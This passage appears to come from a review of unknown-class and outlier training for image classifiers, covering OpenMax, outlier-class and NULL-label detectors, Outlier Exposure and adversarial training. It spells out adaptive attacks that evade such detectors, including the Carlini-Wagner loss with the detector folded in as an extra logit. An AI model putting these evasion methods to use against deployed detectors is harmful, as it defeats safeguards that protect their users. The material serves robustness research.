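| Random noise 2 | 99.0% | 75.3% | 95.1% |

OpenMax gave some protection against the crude target, because no real image has logits of 100 and −100 and OpenMax could detect the attack by its distance from the class mean. Aiming at the mean instead removed nearly all of that protection. Rozsa and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between softmax and OpenMax under this attack, either in how often it succeeded or in how visible the changes were.

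The attack hardly changed the pictures. On a scale where 1 means visually identical, images made with the second target averaged at least 0.95, and the two noise images scored 0.999. OpenMax therefore accepted random noise as a goldfish, and as almost any other class the attacker chose. This is strong evidence that an image can have a convincing activation vector without looking convincing to people.

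Rozsa and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever OpenMax ranked the chosen class first. They did not apply its additional confidence threshold, so the experiment does not show whether these answers would have passed it. OpenMax labelled one altered stingray image a goldfish with a probability of only 0.29, which a threshold might have rejected. However, the search stopped at the first success, and more steps towards the mean would normally have raised the probability. Rozsa and colleagues also expected that an attacker without the stored means could do about as well by averaging the activation vectors of a few correctly classified photographs.

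A related detector failed in a similar way. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, including one by Feinman and colleagues that scores an image by how closely it is surrounded by training images of the same class in the network's last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial examples scored as more typical than the photographs they came from, even though the attack ignored the detector. On MNIST the detector worked until the attack took its score into account. The attacker then had to change the digits more, with the average distance from the original rising from 2.05 to 3.81, and people could begin to notice. (The distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. If every pixel of a digit changed equally, 2.05 would be about 7% of the brightness range per pixel.)

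### An outlier class for adversarial examples

The second kind of repair returns to training on unwanted images. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, reasoned that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data, since otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. They checked this with a statistical test that compares two batches of inputs. For most attacks, 50 to 100 adversarial examples were enough to detect the difference. The test can't identify which inputs in a batch are adversarial, so they added an outlier class to the classifier to judge each input separately.

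Their argument implies only that adversarial examples against one network differ from that network's training data. A second network, trained to recognise those examples, makes different mistakes, and its own adversarial examples need not resemble the first set.

Grosse and colleagues used a single round of the 2014 training recipe, with adversarial examples in place of fooling images. Each training batch had two ordinary inputs for every adversarial one. Grosse and colleagues then attacked the retrained network with images it had not been trained on.

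They used two attacks on MNIST. The fast gradient sign method, which comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every pixel up or down by the same amount ε in a single step. The other, known as JSMA, finds the pixels with the most influence on the answer and changes only those, one after another. The table shows what happened when the training and test attacks were the same, and when they differed:

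| Attack used in training | Attack used in the test | Detected as outlier | Accepted as a wrong digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | One-step, ε = 0.28 | 99.91% | 0.08% |
| Few-pixel | Few-pixel, up to 80 pixels | 83.76% | 16.22% |
| Few-pixel | One-step, ε = 0.275 | 96.6% | 2.95% |
| One-step | Few-pixel, up to 80 pixels | 9.63% | 90.37% |

The extra class lowered accuracy on ordinary digits from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. A network trained on the few-pixel attack also recognised most one-step examples, but a network trained on one-step examples recognised almost none of the few-pixel ones. This is what we would expect if the extra class learns the marks of a particular attack. One-step attacks disturb the whole image, including the empty border, and a network can detect that without learning anything useful about images with only a few changed pixels.

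Grosse and colleagues also tried the method on Android programs, each described by 955 yes-or-no features. After training, one-step examples still fooled the classifier about 92% of the time. The few-feature attack still worked, but had to change 5.8 features on average instead of 2.3.

These tests were better in one respect than reusing old attack images, because the researchers computed new examples against the retrained network. But the one-step attack only pushes an image away from its correct class, without targeting another, so it may push the image into the outlier class. The few-pixel attack targeted a known digit and succeeded far more often.

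*Adversarial Examples* (2018), a review of the field, objected that the experiments used small networks with few classes, and that developers need examples of an attack before they can train a detector for it. Grosse and colleagues added a note to their paper that newer optimisation-based attacks could get past their method but needed more computation.

### A NULL label graded by the size of the change

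New photographs always differ a little from the training images, so a network that learns from an all-or-nothing outlier label to reject every small change may also reject ordinary inputs. In *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017) therefore gave their extra class, NULL, a target probability that grows with the size of the change to the image.

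They first trained a network briefly on clean images. They then attacked it on a separate set of images, changing one pixel at a time until the network's answer was wrong, and recorded how many pixels each image needed. The target NULL probability for a given number of changed pixels is the share of images that needed fewer changes than that, so if 60% did, the target is 0.6. The reasoning is that a change too small to fool the network often should barely affect its answer, while a change large enough to fool it on nearly every image should lead to rejection.

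The known classes share the probability not assigned to NULL. On MNIST, the target for a clean digit was 0.9 for the correct class, with the remaining 0.1 spread over the other nine. For an altered digit with a NULL target of 0.6, the target for the correct class was 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the other nine got about 0.004 each.

Hosseini and colleagues used clean and altered images equally often during the main training. They computed each altered image against the current network, pushing the network's output towards an even spread over the known classes and away from NULL. The attacks therefore changed as the network changed, unlike in Grosse and colleagues' recipe.

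They tested the method on MNIST digits and on 43 classes of German traffic signs. Accuracy on ordinary images changed little, rising from 99.35% to 99.46% on digits and falling from 97.77% to 97.37% on signs.

The attackers in these tests could not see inside the network. They trained a substitute network, made adversarial examples against it and tried them on the real one. An example that also fools the real network is said to transfer. Only some of the attackers could send images to the real network and read its answers. They all trained their substitutes on only 100 labelled digits or 150 labelled signs, plus a few more for checking. Even so, when they tried to make an ordinary MNIST network choose a specific wrong digit, 66% of their examples transferred with a change of 10% of the maximum, and 78% with a change of 20%.

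With the NULL label, none of the examples transferred on MNIST. On traffic signs, almost none transferred when the attack changed a few pixels, and fewer than 10% did when it changed all the pixels slightly. The network usually gave slightly altered signs their original label and heavily altered ones the NULL label. Most of its mistakes were on moderately altered signs.

The attackers who could query the defended network saw its NULL answers, and they did best when they added a NULL class to their substitute model. They therefore knew something about the defence, but Hosseini and colleagues gave no attacker access to the defended network's weights and didn't test fooling images.

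### Background images and null images

An extra class can also be trained on images that don't come from an attack. In *Background Class Defense Against Adversarial Examples*, McCoyd and Wagner (2018) trained a classifier with a large, varied class of background images, meant to fill the space around the borders of the known classes. On EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits, this class helped detect simple attacks but not advanced ones.

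In 2020, a developer trained MNIST classifiers with a null class, using artificial null images generated in several ways during training. The aim was to narrow the set of images classified as each digit until it contained only images that look like that digit. The best networks labelled nearly all adversarial examples "null" and remained highly accurate on ordinary digits. How strongly this result supports the defence depends on whether the attack tried to avoid the null output.

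### One more label to avoid

Carlini and Wagner showed how easily an attack can do that. Their search starts from a real image x and looks for an altered image x′ that gets a chosen label t. It minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( max_{i≠t} z_i(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ )

The first term keeps the image close to the original. In the second, z_t is the logit of the chosen label, and the inner maximum is the highest logit among the other labels. The number c balances the two terms, and κ sets how far z_t should exceed that highest logit.

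If the network has an outlier class, its logit is one more entry in the inner maximum, so the attacker doesn't need a special method for it. For example, suppose the attacker wants an image of an 8 to be read as a 3, and the logits are 9 for "outlier", 5 for "8" and 2 for "3". The gap is 9 − 2 = 7, so the search lowers the outlier logit and raises the logit for "3". Once the outlier logit drops below that of "8", the search lowers the logit for "8" instead, and it continues until "3" has the highest logit.

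Carlini and Wagner rebuilt Grosse and colleagues' outlier-class defense on MNIST, training the network on examples from this stronger attack. When they made new examples against the original, undefended network, the retrained network detected 98.5% of them and correctly classified half of the rest. They then ran the same attack on the retrained network, and it succeeded every time. The average distance between the altered images and the original digits rose only from 2.05 to 2.26, about 10%.

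The attack also worked without knowledge of the exact weights. Carlini and Wagner trained two defended networks, each on a different half of the training data, and attacked one with examples made for the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as between two undefended networks, and the changes to the images were only 4% larger than in the undefended case.

They also tested a separate detector by Gong and colleagues, a second network that judges whether an input is adversarial. Keeping it separate made no difference. Carlini and Wagner combined the two networks into one function with an extra logit:

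z_extra = (D + 1) · (highest known logit)

Here D is the detector's output, which is positive when it classifies an image as adversarial. If the highest logit is positive, the extra label scores highest exactly when D is positive, so the same search can avoid that label. The search again succeeded every time, with an average distance of 2.31.

On CIFAR-10, the extra class was weak even against attackers who didn't know about it. To detect 70% of the adversarial examples, it had to reject 40% of the ordinary photographs. Neither Grosse and colleagues nor Gong and colleagues had claimed their methods would work on CIFAR-10.

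A 10% increase in distance may help against an attacker who can make only small changes to an image, but it doesn't stop someone making a fooling image, who can change as much as they like. Without its first term, the formula describes a search for any image that scores higher for a known class than for the outlier class. Carlini and Wagner didn't run that search, so their results are direct evidence only about adversarial examples, though removing a restriction can't make the attacker's task harder.

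### Testing a defence against new attacks

The same outlier class detected 98.5% of the examples made against another network but none of those made against its own network. Good results on attack images made without regard to a defence are therefore weak evidence of how well it will handle new ones, as the 2014 retraining on digits had already suggested.

How well a detector works depends on the strength of the attack as well as on what the attacker knows. Another of the ten detectors, by Metzen and colleagues, takes its input from the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 network. It caught 99% of examples from simple attacks. Against the stronger search, which was still designed without regard to the detector, the best version that Carlini and Wagner trained caught 81% and raised false alarms on 28% of ordinary photographs.

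Even an adaptive attack can fail because its formula is poorly chosen, which can make a weak defence look moderately strong. Feinman and colleagues had proposed a second detector, which switches parts of the network off at random and measures how much the answers vary. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They found that the score they were using changed too unevenly for gradient search, and replaced it with the sum of the penalties from several copies of the network, each with random parts switched off. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time.

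MNIST can also make a defence look better than it is. Hendrycks and Gimpel detected adversarial digits from statistical patterns in the pixels, but their detector, too, relied on an accidental mark of the attack. Carlini and Wagner found that the patterns came mainly from the border, which is almost always black in MNIST but had faint grey in it after the attack. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving the border alone, and the difference in the borders doesn't exist on CIFAR-10.

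Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend testing a new defence on other datasets besides MNIST, using the strongest known attack and assuming the attacker has full knowledge of the defence. They also ask researchers to publish their code and to report how many adversarial examples a detector catches when it rejects only 1% of ordinary images. Most of the papers they examined had followed none of this advice, and seven of the ten defences had no published code.

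By this standard, OpenMax and the outlier class of Grosse and colleagues have both failed against a suitable adaptive attack. Hosseini and colleagues did not originally test their NULL label against one. It scored perfectly on MNIST against attackers who had learned from 100 digits, while Carlini and Wagner gave their attackers half of the training set and a stronger search. The failure of Grosse's method does not show that the NULL label would also fail, because Hosseini and colleagues kept generating new attacks during training and taught the network to reject them.

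## 2018 to 2026: how unknown classes handle real images of unseen things

Most of the unwanted images that reach a classifier aren't meant to fool it. For example, someone photographs a cat with an app that identifies birds, or a glove passes under the camera on a sorting line. In these cases, the unknown class has to reject kinds of image that its outlier data didn't include, but it doesn't have to withstand a search for images that fool it.

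By 2018, many object detectors, which find and label objects in photographs, used a background class because most of the regions they examine contain nothing of interest. Dhamija and colleagues knew of no formal test of how such a class handles kinds of images absent from training, so they ran one. Vasconcelos had tried something similar in 1995, but with much smaller networks and random patterns as the outlier data.

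### Digits, letters and Devanagari

Their main experiment used digits as the known classes, letters as the outlier data and 10,032 Devanagari characters as the unseen images. The network, LeNet++, reduces each image to two numbers, called its features, before the last layer computes the logits. Because there are only two features, the researchers could plot each image as a point on a plane.

They also introduced a new way to score the result. For any confidence threshold, they count two things:

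- The correct classification rate is the share of known images that the network labels correctly with a confidence above the threshold.
- The false positive rate is the share of unseen images that the network assigns to any known class with at least that confidence.

Moving the threshold traces the Open-Set Classification Rate (OSCR) curve, which shows how many digits the network still classifies correctly at each number of false alarms. Developers can read off its performance at the number of false alarms they can tolerate, whereas a single average over all thresholds can hide poor performance at that point. Plotting accuracy against confidence can also mislead. When Dhamija and colleagues squared all the confidences of an earlier method, its curve looked better, although squaring doesn't change the ranking of the images.

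At a threshold that let through 1% of the Devanagari characters, an ordinary network correctly classified 7.8% of the digits, and a network with an unknown class correctly classified 75.3%. Training on letters had therefore helped with a script the network had never seen. When the threshold let through 10% of the characters, the gap was small, at 90.1% against 93.1%. When it let through only one in 10,000, neither network correctly classified any digits, because a few Devanagari characters still got higher confidence than every digit.

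### One region for everything unknown

The maps show that most Devanagari characters landed in the unknown class's region. The failures came from the many that landed among the digits, some of them far out, where the network is very confident.

Dhamija and colleagues blame the design of the unknown class, which requires the features of all unknown images to lie in one region, even when the images resemble different known classes. A handwritten S looks like a 5 and a Z looks like a 2, but the network has to map both to the same region. Each logit in the last layer is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so the region where the unknown class has the highest logit has flat sides and is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

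A study of skin diseases supports the objection. As Bitterwolf and colleagues describe it, Roy and colleagues (2021) had outlier images that were labelled by disease, so they gave each outlier disease its own output and added up those outputs' probabilities to decide whether to reject an image. This worked much better than putting all the outlier diseases in one class, but the method needs labelled outliers, which most developers don't have.

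The restriction matters less in networks with more features. A two-dimensional map has little room for an eleventh region next to ten digits, but a space with a thousand dimensions has plenty. Every known class also has to fit into one such region, and this works for ImageNet's varied classes because the earlier layers can rearrange the images.

### Asking for equal probabilities instead

Dhamija and colleagues proposed two ways to train on outlier data without an extra output. The Entropic Open-Set loss keeps the usual penalty of −log p_y for known images. For an outlier it uses

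−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ

which is smallest when all K known classes get the same probability. With ten classes, the minimum is about 2.30. If the network gives one class 0.91 and the others 0.01 each, the penalty is 4.15. Its slope for each logit is pₖ − 1/K, so in this example training pushes the top logit down with a force of 0.81 and each of the others up with a force of 0.09. The developers then reject images by thresholding confidence.

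The loss also tends to shrink the features of outliers. If the last layer has no bias terms, a feature vector of all zeros gives equal logits, so shrinking the features is an easy way to equalise the probabilities. In the ordinary digit network, the average Euclidean length of the feature vector was 95 for digits and 32 for Devanagari characters. With the Entropic Open-Set loss, it was 50 for digits and 1.5 for Devanagari characters.

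The Objectosphere loss asks for this difference in length directly. It adds an extra term to the penalty, with F as the feature vector and ‖F‖ as its length:

- For a known image, the term is λ · max(ξ − ‖F‖, 0)².
- For an outlier, the term is λ · ‖F‖².

The extra penalty applies to known images only if their feature vectors are shorter than ξ, and to outliers unless their feature vectors are zero. Developers have to choose both ξ and the penalty's weight, λ, for example by training on half of the outlier classes and testing on the other half.

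A further experiment used ResNet-18, a deeper network with 1,024 features, and CIFAR-10 as the known classes. Half of the class groups in CIFAR-100 served as outlier data and the other half as unseen images. The table gives the share of known images that each network classified correctly at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Known classes | Outlier data | Unseen images | Ordinary network | Unknown class | Entropic Open-Set | Objectosphere |
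|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Letters | Devanagari | 7.8% | 75.3% | 95.8% | 96.6% |
| Digits | Letters | Typeface characters | 49.5% | 90.7% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| Digits | Letters | CIFAR-10 photographs | 92.9% | 97.3% | 98.0% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Half of CIFAR-100 | Other half of CIFAR-100 | 23.4% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 36.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Half of CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 46.0% | 48.0% | 42.8% | 50.7% |

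The new losses clearly beat the unknown class on digits but not on photographs. With house numbers as the unseen images, the Entropic Open-Set loss did worse than no outlier training. Multiplying an Objectosphere network's confidence by the length of its features raised its two scores to 43.3% and 54.5%, the best results on photographs. All the results on photographs were poor in absolute terms. Even the best method lost almost half of the CIFAR-10 images when false alarms were kept at 1%.

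### Outlier Exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed training on large, diverse collections of outliers so that a detector learns to recognise kinds it hasn't seen. For classifiers, their method minimises

average of −log p_y over the known images + λ · average of −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ over the outlier data

Apart from the weight λ, this is the Entropic Open-Set loss. The main difference was the scale of the outlier data. Dhamija and colleagues had used letters or half of CIFAR-100, while Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset collected from the web. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Outlier Exposure with improving detection in language processing and density estimation as well as image classification.

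Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out how Outlier Exposure relates to an unknown class. Let q be the probability that an image comes from the known images, and rₖ the probability of class k if it does. A perfectly trained network with an unknown class gives class k a probability of q · rₖ and "none" a probability of 1 − q. A perfect Outlier Exposure network gives class k

q · rₖ + (1 − q)/K

The unknown-class network would give the same probabilities if it divided the probability of "none" equally among the known classes. For example, with ten classes, q = 0.3 and a top class with rₖ = 0.9, the unknown-class network gives that class 0.27 and "none" 0.70. The Outlier Exposure network gives the class 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34.

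The conversion works in only one direction, because an even spread of probability can mean either that the image is an outlier or that the known classes are hard to tell apart. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with one-euro coins, which have a national design on one side and a common design on the other. Suppose a classifier has to name a coin's country, and the outlier data are poker chips. A perfect Outlier Exposure network gives each of the K countries a probability of 1/K for both the common side of a coin and a poker chip. A network with an unknown class gives that class almost no probability for the common side and almost all of it for the chip.

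### Comparing the two methods under the same training

Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained both methods with the same network design and schedule. In one experiment, the known classes came from CIFAR-10 and the outlier data were nearly nine million photographs from OpenImages. They set thresholds that accepted 95% of the known images and measured how many unknown images were also accepted. For the unknown-class method, they tried both acceptance scores: the total probability of the known classes and the highest probability of any single known class.

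| Unwanted images | Ordinary network | Outlier Exposure | Unknown class, total | Unknown class, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New OpenImages photographs | 63.7% | 3.5% | 0.05% | 1.7% |
| House numbers | 47.9% | 9.6% | 2.4% | 7.5% |
| Faces | 76.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.4% | 54.1% | 72.0% | 55.2% |
| Average of seven unseen kinds | 53.0% | 15.2% | 18.8% | 16.5% |

Both methods helped a lot on images very unlike the known classes but barely helped on CIFAR-100, which looks much like CIFAR-10. With the total as its score, the network with an unknown class rejected nearly every new OpenImages photograph but accepted more CIFAR-100 images than the ordinary network did. It had learned to recognise OpenImages much better than things outside the ten classes in general.

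Across five combinations of known classes and outlier data, ordinary networks let through an average of 60.8% of the images of unseen things. The average was 19.5% for networks trained with Outlier Exposure and 19.3% or 19.6% for those with an unknown class, depending on the score used. Bitterwolf and colleagues found no method clearly best. They recommend the largest single probability as the safest score when developers don't know what images to expect. Outlier training barely changed CIFAR-10 accuracy, which stayed between 95.1% and 95.2%.

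They also tested whether the classifier and the detector should share a network. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, two separate networks with a combined score let through 41.9% of unseen images on average, compared with 33.1% for a single network that did both jobs. Learning to name objects seems to produce features that also help reject unseen ones, which is a reason to prefer an unknown class to a stand-alone filter.

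These results look hard to reconcile with the digit experiment, where the Entropic Open-Set loss did far better than the unknown class. The choice of score doesn't explain that gap, because Dhamija and colleagues also used the largest known-class probability. The theory doesn't predict the gap either, since perfect versions of the two methods hold nearly the same information.

The two-dimensional map is a better explanation. When Dhamija and colleagues moved to 1,024 features, the gap on CIFAR-100 shrank to less than one percentage point, and on house numbers the unknown class did better. They also changed the images and the network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of features. The thresholds also matter, because strict ones exaggerate small differences among the worst mistakes. On Devanagari, the Entropic Open-Set loss led by 20 points at a false positive rate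 of 1% but by only 5 points at 10%. Bitterwolf and colleagues used looser thresholds and, in most of their experiments, far more varied outlier data.

### Dogs, other animals and everything else

Results from small images and ten classes are weak evidence of how a classifier with hundreds of classes will perform. Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022), in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, built three harder tests from ImageNet photographs. They used WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a tree, to choose the classes and control how closely the unseen ones were related to the known ones.

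They trained a ResNet-50 in three ways for each test. The table gives the share of known photographs that it classified correctly while letting through 10% of the unseen ones:

| Known classes | Outlier data | Unseen classes | Ordinary network | Unknown class | Entropic Open-Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116 dog breeds | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 non-animals | 54.9% | 51.9% | 66.7% |
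| 30 hunting dogs | 31 other hunting dogs | 55 other four-legged animals | 44.3% | 33.9% | 47.6% |
| 151 mixed classes | 97 mixed classes | 164 mixed classes | 54.0% | 54.3% | 56.8% |

All the networks trained with outliers rejected new photographs of the outlier classes better than the ordinary network did. Little of this improvement carried over to unseen classes, except when the Entropic Open-Set network had to tell dogs from objects such as trombones and fire engines. Palechor and colleagues conclude that neither method is ready for real use when the known and unseen classes are similar.

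The unknown class helps somewhat on the mixed classes at the strictest thresholds. The ordinary network gave more than 1% of the unseen photographs a confidence that the computer rounded to exactly 1, so no threshold could bring its false positive rate down to 1%. The network with an unknown class could reach that rate and still classify 24.1% of the known photographs correctly.

The comparison is probably unfair to the unknown class. Palechor and colleagues weighted the training data so that every class counted equally, regardless of its number of images, and they suspect that this was too drastic. In the test with dog breeds, the outlier data had about 70,000 images and each breed about 1,000, so each outlier image counted about a seventieth as much as a dog image. Together, the outliers made up about 0.9% of the training weight, compared with 37% for the Entropic Open-Set network. By the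 density-ratio formula, this weighting makes the ideal odds of "unknown" about 70 times lower. In the 2014 experiment on ImageNet, the extra class helped only when it was much larger than the others.

How long to train also mattered as much as the choice of method. Palechor and colleagues used a measure based on the network's confidence on known images and on outliers to decide when to stop training. For the dog breeds, they stopped the ordinary network after 20 passes through the data instead of 120. At a false positive rate of 1%, it classified 54.3% of the dogs correctly, compared with 32.6% after all 120 passes and 53.5% for the Entropic Open-Set network chosen in the same way. They had used the outliers only to decide when to stop the ordinary network, not to train it. Stopping this way made the ordinary network worse on the hunting dogs, however, so it isn't a general substitute for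 outlier training.

### A sixth class for apple leaves

Many practical classifiers are built for a narrow task. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) studied one that sorts photographs of apple leaves into healthy leaves and four diseases. The outlier data were 1,600 photographs from ImageNet-O, a collection of images of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes that ImageNet classifiers tend to misclassify with high confidence. The unseen images showed cars, textures and flowers.

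Shah compared several methods, including one from Liu and colleagues that trains a classifier to produce logits that are high overall for known images and low overall for outliers. The thresholds accepted 95% of the leaves.

| Method | Accuracy on leaves | Cars accepted | Textures accepted | Flowers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 93.4% | 100% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Five separate yes-or-no outputs, no outlier data | 94.2% | 90.4% | 66.0% | 74.5% |
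| Explicit sixth class | 94.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Outlier Exposure | 93.6% | 55.1% | 27.6% | 84.7% |
| Training the level of the logits | 92.3% | 30.6% | 23.1% | 21.2% |

The sixth class was almost perfect and didn't reduce accuracy on leaves. Shah treats it as an upper bound and excludes it from the ranking because it needs labelled outliers from the start. But Outlier Exposure and the logit-level method used the same 1,600 photographs, also labelled as non-leaves, so the sixth class had no extra information.

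Shah trained the sixth-class network differently from the other two methods. It started from general ImageNet weights and had six separate yes-or-no outputs. For the other two, Shah adjusted the finished leaf classifier with a much lower learning rate, because training Outlier Exposure from the beginning was unstable with so few images. It may be hard to train a network to recognize flowers after it has discarded whatever doesn't help to tell leaf diseases apart. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that perfect versions of the sixth class and the logit-level method would rank images in the same order, so the gap between 0.1% and 21.2% on flowers must come from the training.

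The task also suits an unknown class. The leaf photographs all look alike, and almost any other picture differs from them in obvious ways, so 1,600 examples can be enough. A leaf with a sixth disease would be a much harder test and would matter more to a grower. Shah could have used the rarer diseases in the original collection for this test, but removed them to simplify the task.

### The cost for unusual pictures of known things

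A classifier that rejects unfamiliar things should still recognise a cat in a noisy or badly lit photograph, but outlier training can make this harder. Li and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one with Outlier Exposure, using a set of small photographs called TIN-597 as the outlier data. They tested both on shifted images, which show the known classes under changed conditions. Outlier Exposure cut accuracy on these by over 10%. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary test images, which it did not do in experiments by Bitterwolf and colleagues, who used different outlier data and a different network.

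This is probably because the loss rewards uncertain predictions on a very wide range of pictures. A noisy picture of a frog may resemble the outlier data more than it resembles the training pictures of frogs, so the predicted probabilities become more even and "frog" may no longer have the highest one.

In the same study, Outlier Exposure improved the rejection of most unseen classes, but not of MNIST digits, which look nothing like photographs. Li and colleagues object that the method, like a confidence threshold, still measures uncertainty between the known classes. The common side of a euro coin also causes this uncertainty.

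They consider an added class the most natural remedy, but they didn't measure its effect on shifted images. An unknown class might reject the noisy frog instead of calling it a truck. That is safer if a person looks at the rejected pictures, but a self-driving car can't hand every foggy scene to a person.

### Text labels for "none of these"

Developers can add a class to a model such as CLIP without any training, by writing another caption. The obvious caption, "none of these", can't have its usual meaning, because CLIP scores each caption without reference to the others. CLIP also learned from picture captions, which rarely describe what a picture doesn't show.

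Suppose a developer gives CLIP a photograph of an airplane and two captions, "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", which score 0.20 and 0.19. CLIP multiplies the scores by about 100 before applying softmax, so "cat" gets a probability of 0.73. If the developer adds a third caption, "none of these", and it scores 0.17, its probability is only 0.04, and "cat" still has 0.71. If the developer instead adds "a photo of an airplane" and it scores 0.27, its probability is more than 0.99.

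Naming specific unwanted things is therefore more useful than using a general label. The developer can list many of them and reject an image when their combined probability is high. Palechor and colleagues note that WordNet has more than 100,000 classes, too many for an ordinary classifier to learn. They say only methods that compare features, as CLIP does, can handle that many.

A long list can make the system reject images it should accept, because small probabilities add up. If the right known caption scores 0.28 and 10,000 extra captions score 0.20 each, the extra captions together take 77% of the probability. At 0.10 each, they would take almost none. The extra names should therefore be far in meaning from the known classes, but then they are less likely to catch unwanted things that resemble those classes, such as a wolf when the known classes are dog breeds. The word list plays the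 same role as outlier data, and developers face the same problem in choosing it.

### What the choice of outlier data changes

The outlier data often affect the result more than the loss does. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained networks with an unknown class on CIFAR-10 and three different sets of outlier data. With the largest known-class probability as the score and 95% of CIFAR-10 accepted, these shares of unseen images got through:

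| Outlier data | CIFAR-100 | Classrooms | Faces | Static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 24.1% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| OpenImages | 55.2% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.05% |
| House numbers | 62.3% | 58.3% | 78.2% | 98.5% |

The OpenImages networks were also trained on images with stronger random alterations, but this is unlikely to explain such large differences. The network trained on house numbers rejected almost every new house number and accepted nearly all static. House numbers are so easy to tell from CIFAR-10 images that the network could separate the two in training without learning anything else.

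Dhamija and colleagues saw the same thing with digits. Training on letters helped a digit network reject CIFAR photographs, but training on CIFAR photographs didn't help it reject letters. A network can reject photographs by their textured backgrounds, but to reject letters it has to learn which features define a digit. Training on outliers close to the known classes therefore helps more than training on distant ones, although the hunting-dog test on ImageNet shows that closeness alone isn't enough.

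A network can also pick up accidental differences between the training images and the outlier images. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that shrinking the outlier photographs with a different resizing method was enough to spoil the training. The network separated the two sets perfectly by the traces of the resizing and learned nothing that helped with other images. CIFAR-10's pictures were selected from 80 Million Tiny Images, so the two collections share such traces, which probably explains part of the advantage of using 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers.

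Developers can't simply use 80 Million Tiny Images, however, because its creators withdrew it after other researchers pointed out offensive pictures in it. Hendrycks and colleagues offer a cleaned selection of 300,000 images instead in their code repository, *outlier exposure* (2019). They also removed pictures that belong to CIFAR classes, because training on frogs as outliers, for example, would teach the network to reject them.

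An unknown class trained on very little outlier data covers only images similar to its examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outliers. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A sensible developer would use far more than two outlier classes, so the experiment is better evidence of how the failure happens than of how often it would happen in practice. Li and colleagues expect the failure to persist in open settings such as driving, where the unfamiliar objects are different each time.

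## 2019 to 2026: training the unknown class under attack

In the 2014 retraining experiments, each new network was trained on images made to fool earlier networks, not itself. Adversarial training removes this delay by attacking the network in its current state at every training step and immediately training it on the resulting images.

In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues trained their NULL label on attacked images, but they made those images from digits and traffic signs that the network was trained to recognize. From 2019, researchers also attacked pictures of unfamiliar things during training.

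### The min-max objective

The usual attack during training is projected gradient descent (PGD). It first changes each pixel of a picture by a random amount no larger than ε, the perturbation budget, then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the training penalty. If a pixel ends up more than ε from its original value, PGD moves it back to the limit. For colour pictures, researchers often give ε in brightness levels out of 255, so with ε = 8 each value can change by up to about 3% of the full range.

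For a classifier with K known classes and an unknown class, training looks for the weights that minimise

average over known images of max −log p_y(x + δ) + λ · average over outlier data of max −log p_(K+1)(x + δ)

Each maximum is taken over all changes δ that alter no pixel by more than ε, and λ sets how much the outliers count. The attack searches for changes that maximise the penalty, and training adjusts the network to minimise it, hence the name "min-max". The first term trains the network to keep calling a slightly altered picture of a frog "frog", and the second to keep calling a slightly altered unfamiliar picture "unknown". With ε = 0 and λ = 1, this is the ordinary way to train an unknown class.

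Suppose the 784 weights of 0.05 or −0.05 in the earlier linear example now determine the unknown class's lead over a known class, and the lead is 10 on some outlier. Changing each pixel by at most ε can lower the lead by up to 39.2ε. At ε = 0.1, the lead falls to about 6 at worst, so the classifier still rejects the image. At ε = 0.3, it can fall by about 11.8, which lets the known class win. A classifier can therefore resist every attack up to the size used in training and still fail against one three times as large.

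For a deep network, finding the exact maximum is usually impractical. PGD finds a bad case, but not necessarily the worst one, so a stronger attack may still succeed.

### Attacks that start from unfamiliar pictures

*Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) tested existing defences with attacks that start from unfamiliar images. These were ImageNet photographs, everyday scenes from the VOC12 collection, photographs from the internet, MNIST digits and random noise. The attack altered each image slightly to make a CIFAR-10 network assign it to a chosen class.

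ODIN, one of the defences, is a refined form of threshold rejection. It divides the logits by 1,000 before softmax and adjusts each picture slightly to raise the classifier's confidence, which helps separate familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. With a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, ODIN rejected more than 78% of the unaltered images in every collection of unfamiliar images. When the attack altered ImageNet photographs, ODIN missed 68.8% of them at ε = 8 and 97.4% at ε = 16.

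ODIN still caught nearly all the altered noise on the network used for these tests, but missed almost all of it on a network with a different design. Another detector, trained with synthetic outliers, missed no more than 47.5% of the altered images from any collection. Its miss rate stayed well below 100% even when there was no limit on how much the attack could change an image. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that this network's gradients gave the attack little useful information, so the result may be due more to a weak attack than to a strong defence.

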